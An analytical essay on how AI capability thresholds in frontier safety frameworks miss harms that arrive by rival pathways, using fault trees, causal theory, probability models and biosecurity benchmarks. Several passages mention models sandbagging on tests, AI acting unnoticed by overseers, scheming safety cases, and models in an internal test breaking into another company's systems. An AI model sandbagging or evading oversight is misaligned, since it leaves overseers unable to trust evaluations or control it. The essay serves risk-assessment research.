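# Rival causal pathways that bypass the capability an AI warning indicator monitors

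## What a capability indicator assumes about how harm happens

A capability indicator measures what an AI system can do, as an early warning of a particular harm. Before releasing a model, companies that build the most advanced systems routinely check, for instance, how much it would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, or how well it breaks into computer networks. The company or a regulator sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level at which it says it will act, usually by adding safeguards or delaying release. A clear reading is a result that puts the capability below the threshold or finds it absent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published policies, reports that most of them set such thresholds.

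When a test doesn't find a capability in a model, people are reassured because they believe the harm would require that capability. If that belief is wrong, the danger can grow even when the test is accurate and the model lacks the capability. Better tests don't fix this, because the mistake is in the account of how the harm happens, which somebody has to settle before anyone can decide what to test.

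### From a threat model to a threshold

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with which capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as a model of one possible causal pathway, meaning a single sequence of causes that ends in the harm. The paper divides a pathway into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write targeted phishing emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems, and sells the contents to a state that copies a weapon, which eventually leads to deaths. Bernardi and colleagues add that any real case involves a huge number of causal steps, which analysts could sort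 into these stages in several equally valid ways.

To build an indicator, the analyst looks along the chain of events leading to harm for a step that is hard today and that AI might make easy. The analyst then names the capability that would make it easy, designs a test for it, and sets the score that counts as too high. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a rule for choosing the capability: an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm.

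Karnofsky (2024) made an early and unusually explicit attempt at this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (He discloses in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he discusses.) A tripwire capability is an AI capability that could pose a serious risk of catastrophe and so should trigger strong, possibly costly precautions. A tripwire is the "if" in what he calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have precautions Y in place or delay the model.

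One of Karnofsky's six tripwires concerns basic chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, in which case a model that advised as well as the expert could coach everyone with access to it. Karnofsky therefore set the tripwire at an AI that can advise someone as effectively as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of succeeding with a college education, moderate time and money, and no deep relevant expertise. Based on estimates for COVID-19, he thought trillions of dollars in damage was plausible.

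The ideal test would give the model to determined novices and compare them with a control group without it. Nobody can run that experiment with a real weapon, so he proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could run in principle, such as having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task of similar difficulty. Easier tests can stand in for these if they measure prerequisites, since a model that fails a prerequisite would presumably fail the whole task. He warned that easy tests are reassuring only while models do badly on them, which is largely no longer the case in this field. As CSIS notes, by 2025 frontier models were beating expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests.

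Karnofsky chose his tripwires by five criteria:

- The capability connects to a plausible threat model, meaning that a model with it would add to the risks society already faces.
- Keeping that risk low could take demanding precautions.
- The potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
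- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The process for selecting tripwires does not check whether the harm depends on the capability. A tripwire can still be a good alarm, because a capability that adds serious risk deserves a warning whether or not the harm could happen by other routes. But a clear reading is reassuring only if the harm is unlikely without the capability, so it can provide little reassurance when other routes are probable.

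Karnofsky called the list a sketch and acknowledged gaps in it. "No AI risk is only about AI", he wrote, pointing out that controls on materials could limit the risk whatever models can do. He also suggested that specialised biological design tools might need their own tripwires. He dropped some candidate capabilities because another tripwire looked like a good early sign of them, which also assumes that capabilities arrive in a particular order.

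### Three sources of expertise

A simplified case makes the structure easier to see. Suppose a developer tests whether a model, unaided by other software, has the expert knowledge needed for a biological attack. Suppose also that an attack needs intent, materials and expertise, and that the expertise could come from the model, from a weaker model using specialist software, or from a human expert. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

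$$H = I \land M \land (E_{\text{model}} \lor E_{\text{software}} \lor E_{\text{human}})$$

$H$ is the attack, $I$ intent, $M$ materials, and each $E$ a source of expertise. Any one source, together with intent and materials, completes a pathway. The test measures $E_{\text{model}}$ alone. If the result is clear and correct, that term drops out and this remains:

$$H = I \land M \land (E_{\text{software}} \lor E_{\text{human}})$$

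The two remaining routes are rival pathways, which lead to the same harm without depending on the monitored capability. A bypass occurs when the harm, or the means to cause it, arrives by a rival pathway while the indicator shows no warning.

Expertise is a matter of degree. A CSIS guide pictures each actor on a ladder whose rungs are the resources the actor can already draw on, such as money, materials, staff, tools and know-how. The ladder leads up to a gate, the point where the harm becomes feasible. A state laboratory starts near the top and a novice near the bottom, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other. The guide also shows that results depend on which rung a test measures. In one study, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A 153-participant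 trial in an actual laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. An indicator that measures written knowledge is therefore fairly weak evidence about the ability to carry out the work, and the reverse is also true.

### What developers infer from a clear reading

The assumption that harm requires the capability is clearest in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the "main foreseeable paths" through which a model could cause severe harm, then determining the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause that harm. Google considers a model that reaches none of these levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment because it "should not possess the capabilities required to ..." to these harm scenarios.

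The inference depends on the word "required", which applies to the paths that Google's analysts foresaw and thought important enough to call main ones. A model that could contribute to harm along another path, without these capabilities, would still pass the rule. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, tries to test models with the scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through many steps) that users are likely to add, monitors models after release, and keeps looking for further areas of risk. These measures probably catch some of what the rule misses, but they don't change the inference.

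Google's claim is also narrower than a casual reader might think. Google measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a baseline without generative AI, much as Karnofsky counted only risk beyond what society already faces. The human expert in the example is part of that baseline. This comparison is reasonable when a company is deciding what precautions its own model needs, but it isn't grounds for concluding that an attack is unlikely. Treating the weaker model with specialist software as part of the background is harder to justify, because that route is itself a product of AI progress.

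Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) builds a causal assumption into one of its thresholds. The threshold covers AI that could stand in for the few specialists whose knowledge Anthropic considers "currently the primary barrier" to new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If the primary barrier changed, the threshold would be in the wrong place. Another threshold depends partly on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if its users gave it more access, and Anthropic accordingly heads the column "capability or usage threshold". Since October 2024 the company has also asked for an affirmative case that a model is far from its thresholds, instead of a fixed set of tests, partly because predefined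 tests may miss emerging risks. Its newer Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must assess the overall level of risk as well as each threat.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level must have them during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the capability belongs to the model and its equipment together. In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken into another AI company's systems, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*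 that the company was rewriting the framework.

The companies also disagree about which pathways deserve an indicator. Karnofsky had a tripwire for persuasion, and Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. So "below all thresholds" means different things at different companies. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's approach covers only specific, measurable dangers for which someone can name a threat model that is plausible, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. If he is right, a harm that builds up slowly, and that people could in principle reverse at each point, would never get an indicator, however large it became.

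### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Setting the limit on the harm itself might avoid the problem. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI company might require that a system increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

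A limit of this kind applies however the harm comes about, at least in principle. To estimate the probability of an attack in the example, an analyst has to count the specialist software and the human expert as well as the model. But whoever sets the limit must first decide which scenarios are in scope, and that can narrow it again. Limiting only the *increase* in probability due to one system also narrows it, because this leaves out every route that doesn't involve that system.

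Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for most decisions, so they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the pathways from risk factors to harm. It would set the capability thresholds at the point where risk would exceed the acceptable level. This is more principled than picking thresholds by intuition, and probably the best use of poor estimates. But if the risk model omits a pathway, the resulting thresholds won't account for the risk from it.

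### Bypass and measurement failure

A clear reading can also mislead without a bypass, because the measurement has failed. The test may be too weak to draw out what the model knows. The model may underperform, perhaps deliberately (known as sandbagging, which OpenAI lists among the areas it is still researching). Or the developer may have set the threshold too high, so that a model scoring below it can already do damage. In the example, such a failure would mean that the model has enough expertise to matter and the indicator misses it, whereas in a bypass the indicator is right about the model and the attacker gets the expertise elsewhere.

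If a perfect test of the same capability, with the threshold in the right place, would have given a warning, the measurement was at fault. If not, the harm came by a bypass. The distinction matters because the usual repairs for a bad measurement (harder questions, more skilful prompting, a lower threshold) do not address a bypass, such as help from a human expert.

Whether a pathway bypasses the indicator or reveals a measurement failure depends on how the developer defined the capability. A weaker model that becomes dangerous when given specialist software bypasses a test of what models know unaided. But if the developer meant to measure models together with the tools people will give them, as Google tries to, missing that combination is a measurement failure. A broader definition can therefore bring some rival pathways under the indicator, but not all of them, because no test of an AI system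 detects a human chemist or biologist willing to help.

Harm can occur even if the monitored model lacks the capability that an indicator tracks. Software, another model or a person may supply the capability, or the harm may not require it at all. For instance, an indicator might measure an AI's ability to act without its overseers noticing, but an AI with enough authority could do severe damage in plain view or by mistake.

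Harm can also build up across society without any AI seeking power, as people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, until they have little influence left. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among their three example threat models. Every AI system involved could stay below the thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated research, though Anthropic's threshold for heavy reliance might cover some of this harm.

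## What a clear reading is worth when other pathways exist

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long dealt with disasters that can happen in several ways, and one of their standard tools is the fault tree. It starts from the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, and traces it back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur. An OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. The first large-scale use was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. As a fault tree, the biological attack with three possible sources of expertise looks like this:

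```
Attack (AND)
├── Intent
├── Materials
└── Expertise (OR)
    ├── The model's own knowledge
    ├── A weaker model with specialist software
    └── A human expert
```

The entries at the ends of the branches are basic events. A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any of them makes it insufficient. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates this with a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. Online viewers can ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish on an underwater camera, and the lock operator can watch the same feed. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the viewers and the operator both fail to act, and these are the two minimal cut sets. A power failure together with an inattentive operator is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal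 because the power failure alone is enough.

Multiplying out the formula for the attack gives its minimal cut sets:

$$I \land M \land (E_{\text{model}} \lor E_{\text{software}} \lor E_{\text{human}}) = (I \land M \land E_{\text{model}}) \lor (I \land M \land E_{\text{software}}) \lor (I \land M \land E_{\text{human}})$$

There are three pathways, one for each source of expertise. All three include intent and materials, but only one includes the monitored capability, $E_{\text{model}}$.

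A clear reading therefore rules out the harm only if the monitored capability is in every minimal cut set, because then no set can be complete without it. If even one minimal cut set lacks the capability, all the events in that set can occur while the reading is clear and correct. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) lists the smallest sets of events whose prevention would guarantee safety. For the attack, these sets are intent alone, materials alone, and all three sources of expertise together, so the absence of model knowledge doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

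A capability can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, and the first condition is much easier to meet. Caltais and colleagues call a basic event relevant if, in some situation, it alone tips the system into failure, and they note that this is equivalent to the event belonging to at least one minimal cut set. Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires select capabilities that are relevant in roughly this sense. Some reviewers also check whether the harm requires the capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) treats credible pathways that don't require the tested capabilities as weakening the theoretical basis of the company's safety argument.

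### The short circuit and the oil stove

$E_{\text{model}}$ is the kind of cause that Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, called an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. He imagined a house fire that investigators blame on an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, and the short circuit was a necessary part of the set. The set itself was unnecessary because a different one, such as one that included an overturned oil stove, could have set the same house alight.

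Mackie's general formula for a result with such a cause is $(A \land X) \lor Y$. In the attack example, $A$ is the model's knowledge, $X$ is intent and materials, and $Y$ covers the two other ways to complete an attack. A clear reading rules out $A \land X$ but leaves $Y$ unchanged. Mackie noted that if an INUS condition appears in every minimal sufficient condition, it is also necessary, which is equivalent to the rule about cut sets. He also required the formula to include *all* the minimal sufficient conditions, so an analyst who has forgotten a pathway can apply the rule correctly and still get the wrong answer.

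Mackie's analysis also helps interpret incidents. If investigators establish that a model's advice caused an attack, then on his account they have shown that the advice was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for that attack, and that no separate sufficient set was present. They haven't shown that the next attacker will need a model. If an attacker gets complete instructions from both a model and a human expert, two of the three formal definitions of causation that Caltais and colleagues apply to fault trees would count both sources as causes, although removing either one alone would have changed nothing. So a long record of AI-assisted attacks, though good evidence that the capability is dangerous, would be rather poor evidence that the world is safe without it.

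### Adding probabilities

Ruling the harm out entirely is a demanding standard, and few indicators in any field would meet it. The more practical question is how much a clear reading should lower the estimated risk. For this, let $r$ be the probability, over a year, that the harm comes about through the monitored pathway if the capability is present. Let $b$ be the background risk, meaning the probability over the same year that it comes about through any of the rival pathways. If the two are independent, then:

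$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{capability present}) = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - b)$$

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{capability absent}) = b$$

The year passes safely only if the monitored pathway produces no harm (probability $1 - r$) and the rival pathways produce none either (probability $1 - b$). Statisticians call this model a leaky noisy-OR. It is an OR because either route is enough to cause harm, and noisy because a cause can be present without producing its effect. The leak is the chance that the effect occurs without any of the causes in the model. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) describes the leak as a cause that is always switched on, a description that suits $b$ because $b$ applies whatever the test finds.

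Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, used the model for a system that diagnoses root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist put the chance of late-season growth at 10% with none of the listed causes, 60% after a warm autumn, and 80% after late pruning. For a year with both, the formula gives 91%, and the pathologist's own estimate was 90%. (Henrion's figures for single causes include the base rate $b$, whereas $r$ here excludes it.) This is one expert's estimate for one kind of plant, but it suggests that the formula isn't a strange way to combine causes.

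Now take a perfect test, a 20% chance before testing that the capability is present, and $r$ = 5% a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Writing $p$ for the 20%, the overall risk before anyone runs the test is:

$$P(\text{harm}) = p\,[1 - (1 - r)(1 - b)] + (1 - p)\,b = b + p\,r\,(1 - b)$$

If $b$ is 1%, the overall risk is 1.99%, and a clear reading roughly halves it to 1%. If $b$ is 0.1%, a clear reading cuts the overall risk from 1.10% to 0.10%, an elevenfold reduction.

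The two reductions are almost identical, at about one percentage point each, because a clear reading removes the monitored pathway's contribution, $p\,r\,(1-b)$, which hardly depends on $b$ when $b$ is small. But the probability that remains differs. Reliability engineers have a standard measure for this, Fussell-Vesely importance, which *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) defines as the share of the top event's total probability attributable to one basic event. For the monitored capability, it is about 50% when $b$ is 1% and 91% when $b$ is 0.1%.

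Harm arrives with no alarm beforehand when the capability is absent and a rival pathway succeeds, which has probability $(1-p)\,b$. With $b$ at 1%, that is 0.8% out of a total of 1.99%, or 40% of all harms. With $b$ at 0.1%, it is 7% of all harms. Background risk accounts for slightly more than these figures, because rival pathways also operate in years when the capability is present. With $b$ at 1%, about a tenth of harms come by a rival pathway while the alarm happens to be on. Someone checking the indicator's record afterwards would probably count those harms as successful warnings, though the capability did not cause them.

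The annual risk also accumulates. If $b$ stays at 1% and the years are independent, the chance of the harm occurring at least once in ten years is 9.6%, even if every annual reading is clear and correct.

### Why a better test leaves background risk alone

Real tests are imperfect, and it's natural to respond to doubts about an indicator by improving the test. Let $q$ be the chance that the capability is present despite a clear reading. The risk after that reading is then:

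$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{clear reading}) = b + q\,r\,(1 - b)$$

Better tests reduce $q$, and a perfect test would reduce it to zero, leaving a risk of $b$. No improvement to the test can lower the risk below $b$, because the test examines only the model, while $b$ depends on chemists, software and other people's models.

Suppose a test gives no false alarms but catches the capability only 80% of the time, and a clear reading leaves a 4.8% chance that the capability is there. If $b$ is 1%, the remaining risk is 1.24%, and perfecting the test would cut it by about a fifth, to 1%. If $b$ is 0.1%, the remaining risk is 0.34%, and perfecting the test would cut it by 70%, to 0.10%. The same engineering effort removes a much larger share of the risk when there is little risk from other pathways. A developer deciding whether to spend another month on harder test questions would therefore benefit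 from at least a rough estimate of $b$ first.

The floor also matters for the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues propose. If a regulator accepted a 0.5% annual risk of this kind of attack from all sources, and $b$ were 1%, the risk would exceed the limit even if perfect tests gave clear readings on every model on the market.

Current practice focuses mostly on what tests can measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on model capabilities and on propensities such as sandbagging, and give less systematic attention to deployment context and affordances (roughly, what a model's surroundings allow it to do). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that many cyber thresholds rest solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios. This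 is understandable, since developers can measure capabilities before release, but it means most of the available evidence is about $r$ and $q$, and very little is about $b$.

### Pathways with shared causes

The formula treats the monitored and rival pathways as independent, but in the fault tree they aren't, because every route to the attack needs intent and materials. Suppose someone with both turns up in one year out of ten. To keep $r$ at 5% and $b$ at 1%, the model's help must lead to an attack in half of those years, and the rival pathways in a tenth of them. When the capability is present, the risk is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or 5.5%, instead of the 5.95% that independence gives, because some attackers who could succeed with the model would have succeeded anyway. The overall risk before testing is 1.90%, a clear reading still cuts it to 1%, and 42% of harms come without an alarm. This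 dependence makes a clear reading worth slightly less, but the difference is too small to matter given how rough the inputs are.

AI progress is a more important shared cause. NASA's handbook warns engineers that a single manufacturing defect can make a set of identical valves fail together. A general advance in AI could similarly give the newest model expert knowledge and make weaker models better at using specialist software. If so, the capability and a high background risk would tend to occur together, and a clear reading would be evidence that *both* are low.

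To see how much this helps, suppose $b$ is 3% in worlds where the capability is present and 0.5% in worlds where it is absent, so the average is still 1%. A clear reading now cuts the overall risk from 1.97% to 0.5%, and only 20% of harms come without an alarm, half the previous share. This is a point in favour of single-capability indicators, but how far it applies depends on the pathway. It seems plausible for a weaker model with software, at least when similar research improves both. It doesn't apply to a human expert, whose willingness to help doesn't depend on whether a model passes a test.

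### Attackers who switch

So far, we have treated $b$ as fixed. But attackers who find one route closed may try another, which criminologists call displacement. This matters most after an alarm. Suppose the capability is present, $b$ is 1%, and the developer responds with safeguards that completely stop the model from helping. If nobody switches, the risk falls from 5.95% to 1%. If two-fifths of the blocked risk moves to the rival pathways, it adds 2 percentage points to $b$, and the risk falls only to about 3%. A new test with the safeguards on would give a clear reading in either case.

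The classic evidence comes from aviation. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors in airports reduced skyjackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortifying embassies had a similar result in the long run, with fewer sieges and more assassinations. A later meta-analysis of five studies, summarised by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, found that tighter airport security in the 1970s led to about six fewer hijackings per unit of time, and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Taking all attacks together, the effect wasn't statistically significant. An indicator that counted hijackings would have shown a great success. (These are not independent confirmations, as four of the five studies drew on the same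 two decades that Enders and Sandler covered.)

Displacement isn't always this strong. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, reviewed studies of many kinds of crime published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some. Of 33 that looked for the opposite effect, in which crime also falls in places or at times the measure did not target, 30 found it. CREST adds that displacement doesn't mean a measure has failed, since the crimes that move may be fewer or less serious than the ones it prevents.

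However, most of the displacement in these studies was a change of place, whereas an attacker who swaps a model for a human expert changes methods. CREST found only a handful of studies with evidence of a change in method, and names terrorism as an area where this gap matters. In one of its cases, which closely resembles the running example, traffickers used people to get past a technical barrier. After Rotterdam's port introduced new security measures, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking and helped organised criminals by bypassing checks or handing over information and access cards.

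For AI, there is evidence that switching models is easy, but little evidence of how often attackers switch because of a safeguard. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the malicious users it catches increasingly appear to use several models. In one case, a probably Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers leaving heavily guarded American models for open-source alternatives, some of them Chinese. These researchers are legitimate users, so their switching is weak evidence about criminals, but criminals can use the same alternatives.

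Displacement can also distort estimates of $b$. If analysts estimate $b$ from a period when attackers had a helpful model, they will count few attacks by other means, because the attackers had no reason to use them. The background risk without that model would be higher.

### Indicators that lose value over time

Even if no attacker reacts to a safeguard, $b$ can rise as tools spread. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one likely cause. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of these models is closing its AI capability gap with the United States. If a downloadable model with the right software can soon do what only the newest model could, each clear reading on the newest model loses value.

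The table below shows the effect when the background risk starts at 0.1% and doubles each year. The doubling is assumed for illustration. The test stays perfect, and $p$ and $r$ stay at 20% and 5%.

| Year | Background risk, and so risk after a clear reading | Risk before the test | Share of risk that a clear reading removes | Harms without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 91% | 7% |
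| 1 | 0.2% | 1.20% | 83% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.40% | 71% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.79% | 55% | 36% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.58% | 38% | 50% |

By year four, the risk remaining after a clear reading is higher than the risk in year zero before anyone had run a test. The test results would not show this. A developer could correctly report "clear" five times in a row, and most readers would presumably take the fifth report to mean the same as the first.

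Some companies define their thresholds in a way that makes the problem worse. Amazon's critical threshold for cyberattacks, reproduced by Jackson and colleagues in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, counts only the uplift a model provides beyond other publicly available research or tools. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), bases its thresholds on how far a frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. As public tools improve, the same model provides less additional help and is less likely to uniquely enable a threat, so it moves further below these thresholds while the total danger grows.

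Like Google's baseline, such a definition can suit a company's decisions about its own model, but it is almost backwards as a warning for anyone else. A government deciding whether to prepare for more cyberattacks could see repeated clear readings because the means of attack had become common.

Pathways can change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to run a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. By that November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. An estimate of background risk that was reasonable in January 2025 would have needed revision well before December, so it seems unwise to set $b$ when writing a threshold and never update it.

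### When background risk is small

Single-pathway indicators are still very informative when background risk is low. At $b$ = 0.01%, with the other numbers unchanged, a clear reading cuts the risk about a hundredfold, from 1.01% to 0.01%, and fewer than 1% of harms come without an alarm. Such an indicator would be among the better ones in any field, even though it breaks the strict rule because some minimal cut sets don't include the monitored capability.

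Alarms are also useful when $b$ is higher. When $b$ is 1%, an alarm raises the estimated risk about threefold, from 1.99% to 5.95%. The monitored pathway contributes about one percentage point to the overall risk at every value of $b$ in the table, and this is the part a developer can reduce. The possibility that an attacker could hire a chemist limits what a clear reading proves, but it isn't a reason to stop testing.

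Whether $b$ counts as small depends on the pathway being watched. A clear reading at least halves the risk when $b$ is no larger than about $p \times r$, which is 1% in the example. With $b$ at 1%, a clear reading would cut the risk from 3.97% to 1% if experts had put $p$ at 60%, but only from 1.10% to 1% if they had put $p$ at 2%. Clear readings are therefore most valuable when they are surprising, and are worth little for capabilities that nobody thought the model had, unless $b$ is tiny.

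The main difficulty with this defence is knowing that $b$ is small. It covers every other route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of, and a small chance of being badly wrong about it can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that $b$ is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. After a clear reading from a perfect test, the analyst's estimate of the risk should be 0.59%, nearly six times 0.1%.

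## When tools supply what the model does not know

Of the routes that make up background risk in the attack example, a weaker model with specialist software is the one AI developers influence most, and probably the one that changes fastest. What does the work on this route is a tool-augmented system, meaning a model together with the software, memory, data and permissions it works with. (External reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case count eleven components in such a system.)

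### How a system can outperform its model

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step task correctly about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) if a single mistake ruins the result. This assumes the model works through the task once, using only its own knowledge. The success rate can be much higher without any change to the model.

Some of the steps will require facts or calculations. A model that doesn't know a fact can search for it, and a model that calculates unreliably can run a program. It still has to choose a source or program that fits the question, but this is usually easier than producing the answer unaided. If lookup and computation make five of the ten steps nearly certain, the success rate rises to 33%.

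Feedback helps with the other five steps. When a program crashes or a simulation gives an absurd result, the model tries again. If a check catches every mistake and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, each of these steps succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task succeeds 82% of the time.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of correction in a real laboratory. A model wrote programs for a liquid-handling robot. The first drafts often contained programming errors, so a human assistant passed the exact error messages back, and the model consistently fixed them in one round. All three runs on the robot then worked. The model did worse in simulated tests, possibly because it didn't always check its own work there, whereas the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran.

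A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but a system with memory can handle longer tasks by saving intermediate results, then resuming later or handing them to another copy of the model. No single session has to contain the whole task. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that a different agent might later retrieve a stored result without any sign that it came from an earlier run.

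Repeated attempts can also make up for a lack of skill. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, which a user can run in parallel. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

Retries of either kind depend on a person or program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A computer can often do this in programming, but in biology the check may be an experiment or the kind of expert judgement the attacker was missing. Tools are therefore likely to help most in fields where answers are easy to check.

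### Language models with biological software

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested whether language models could operate specialist protein-design software. The researchers, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, took a computational workflow with potential for misuse and split it into one planning task and eight execution tasks. They gave 15 models ten runs at each. Seven models refused every task. Among the other eight, only Gemini 3 Pro achieved a perfect score at least once on all eight execution tasks. Multiplying its success rates, in task order, estimates its chance of completing the whole workflow:

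$$1 \times 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.027$$

That is about 2.7%. The figure is probably too high for a model working alone, because each task supplied the correct answers to earlier tasks where the model needed them, and the researchers had already installed the software. It may be too low for a patient user, since the same rates would give 16% with a second try at each step and a reliable way to recognise a right answer. The estimate is also very uncertain, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

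Cai and colleagues compared the models with 11 human experts, who did three of the nine tasks without AI assistance. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Task | Human experts | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the workflow | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design software | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choosing among the results | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The experts had only an hour for the planning task, so their score on it may understate their ability. They did best at running the software, where those who had used such programs before averaged 0.94 and the rest averaged 0.72.

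Some of the models' low scores had little to do with biology. Two open-weight models often gave up on a task before using any tools, and they averaged 0.48 and 0.29 at running the software. On the runs they didn't abandon, they averaged 0.96 and 0.97. Excluding abandoned runs inflates any average, and the remaining samples are small, but better scaffolding could plausibly prevent many of these failures without adding to what the models know.

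The seven refusals are evidence about safeguards, but they don't show what those models could do if they complied. ABLE's models are also no longer the most advanced. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a 2026 model tested with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. The 2.7% is therefore a poor guide to what a current system could do.

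ABLE had no condition without the software, so it can't show how much the software contributed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted that comparison in *DRYLAB-Bench*, with 15 newer models and 30 scenarios. They scored each model's proposals against existing laboratory measurements, with zero as the average of the measured alternatives and one unit as a standard deviation. The pooled score was 0.359 in a single attempt without tools, and 0.475 after up to four rounds of revision with six specialist programs.

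In the second condition, the share of proposals in the top tenth of measured alternatives rose fairly modestly, from 21.4% to 23.5%. That condition gave the models more attempts as well as tools, and Wang and colleagues found their control, which had repeated attempts but no tools, too noisy to separate the two effects. The rise therefore can't be credited to the tools alone.

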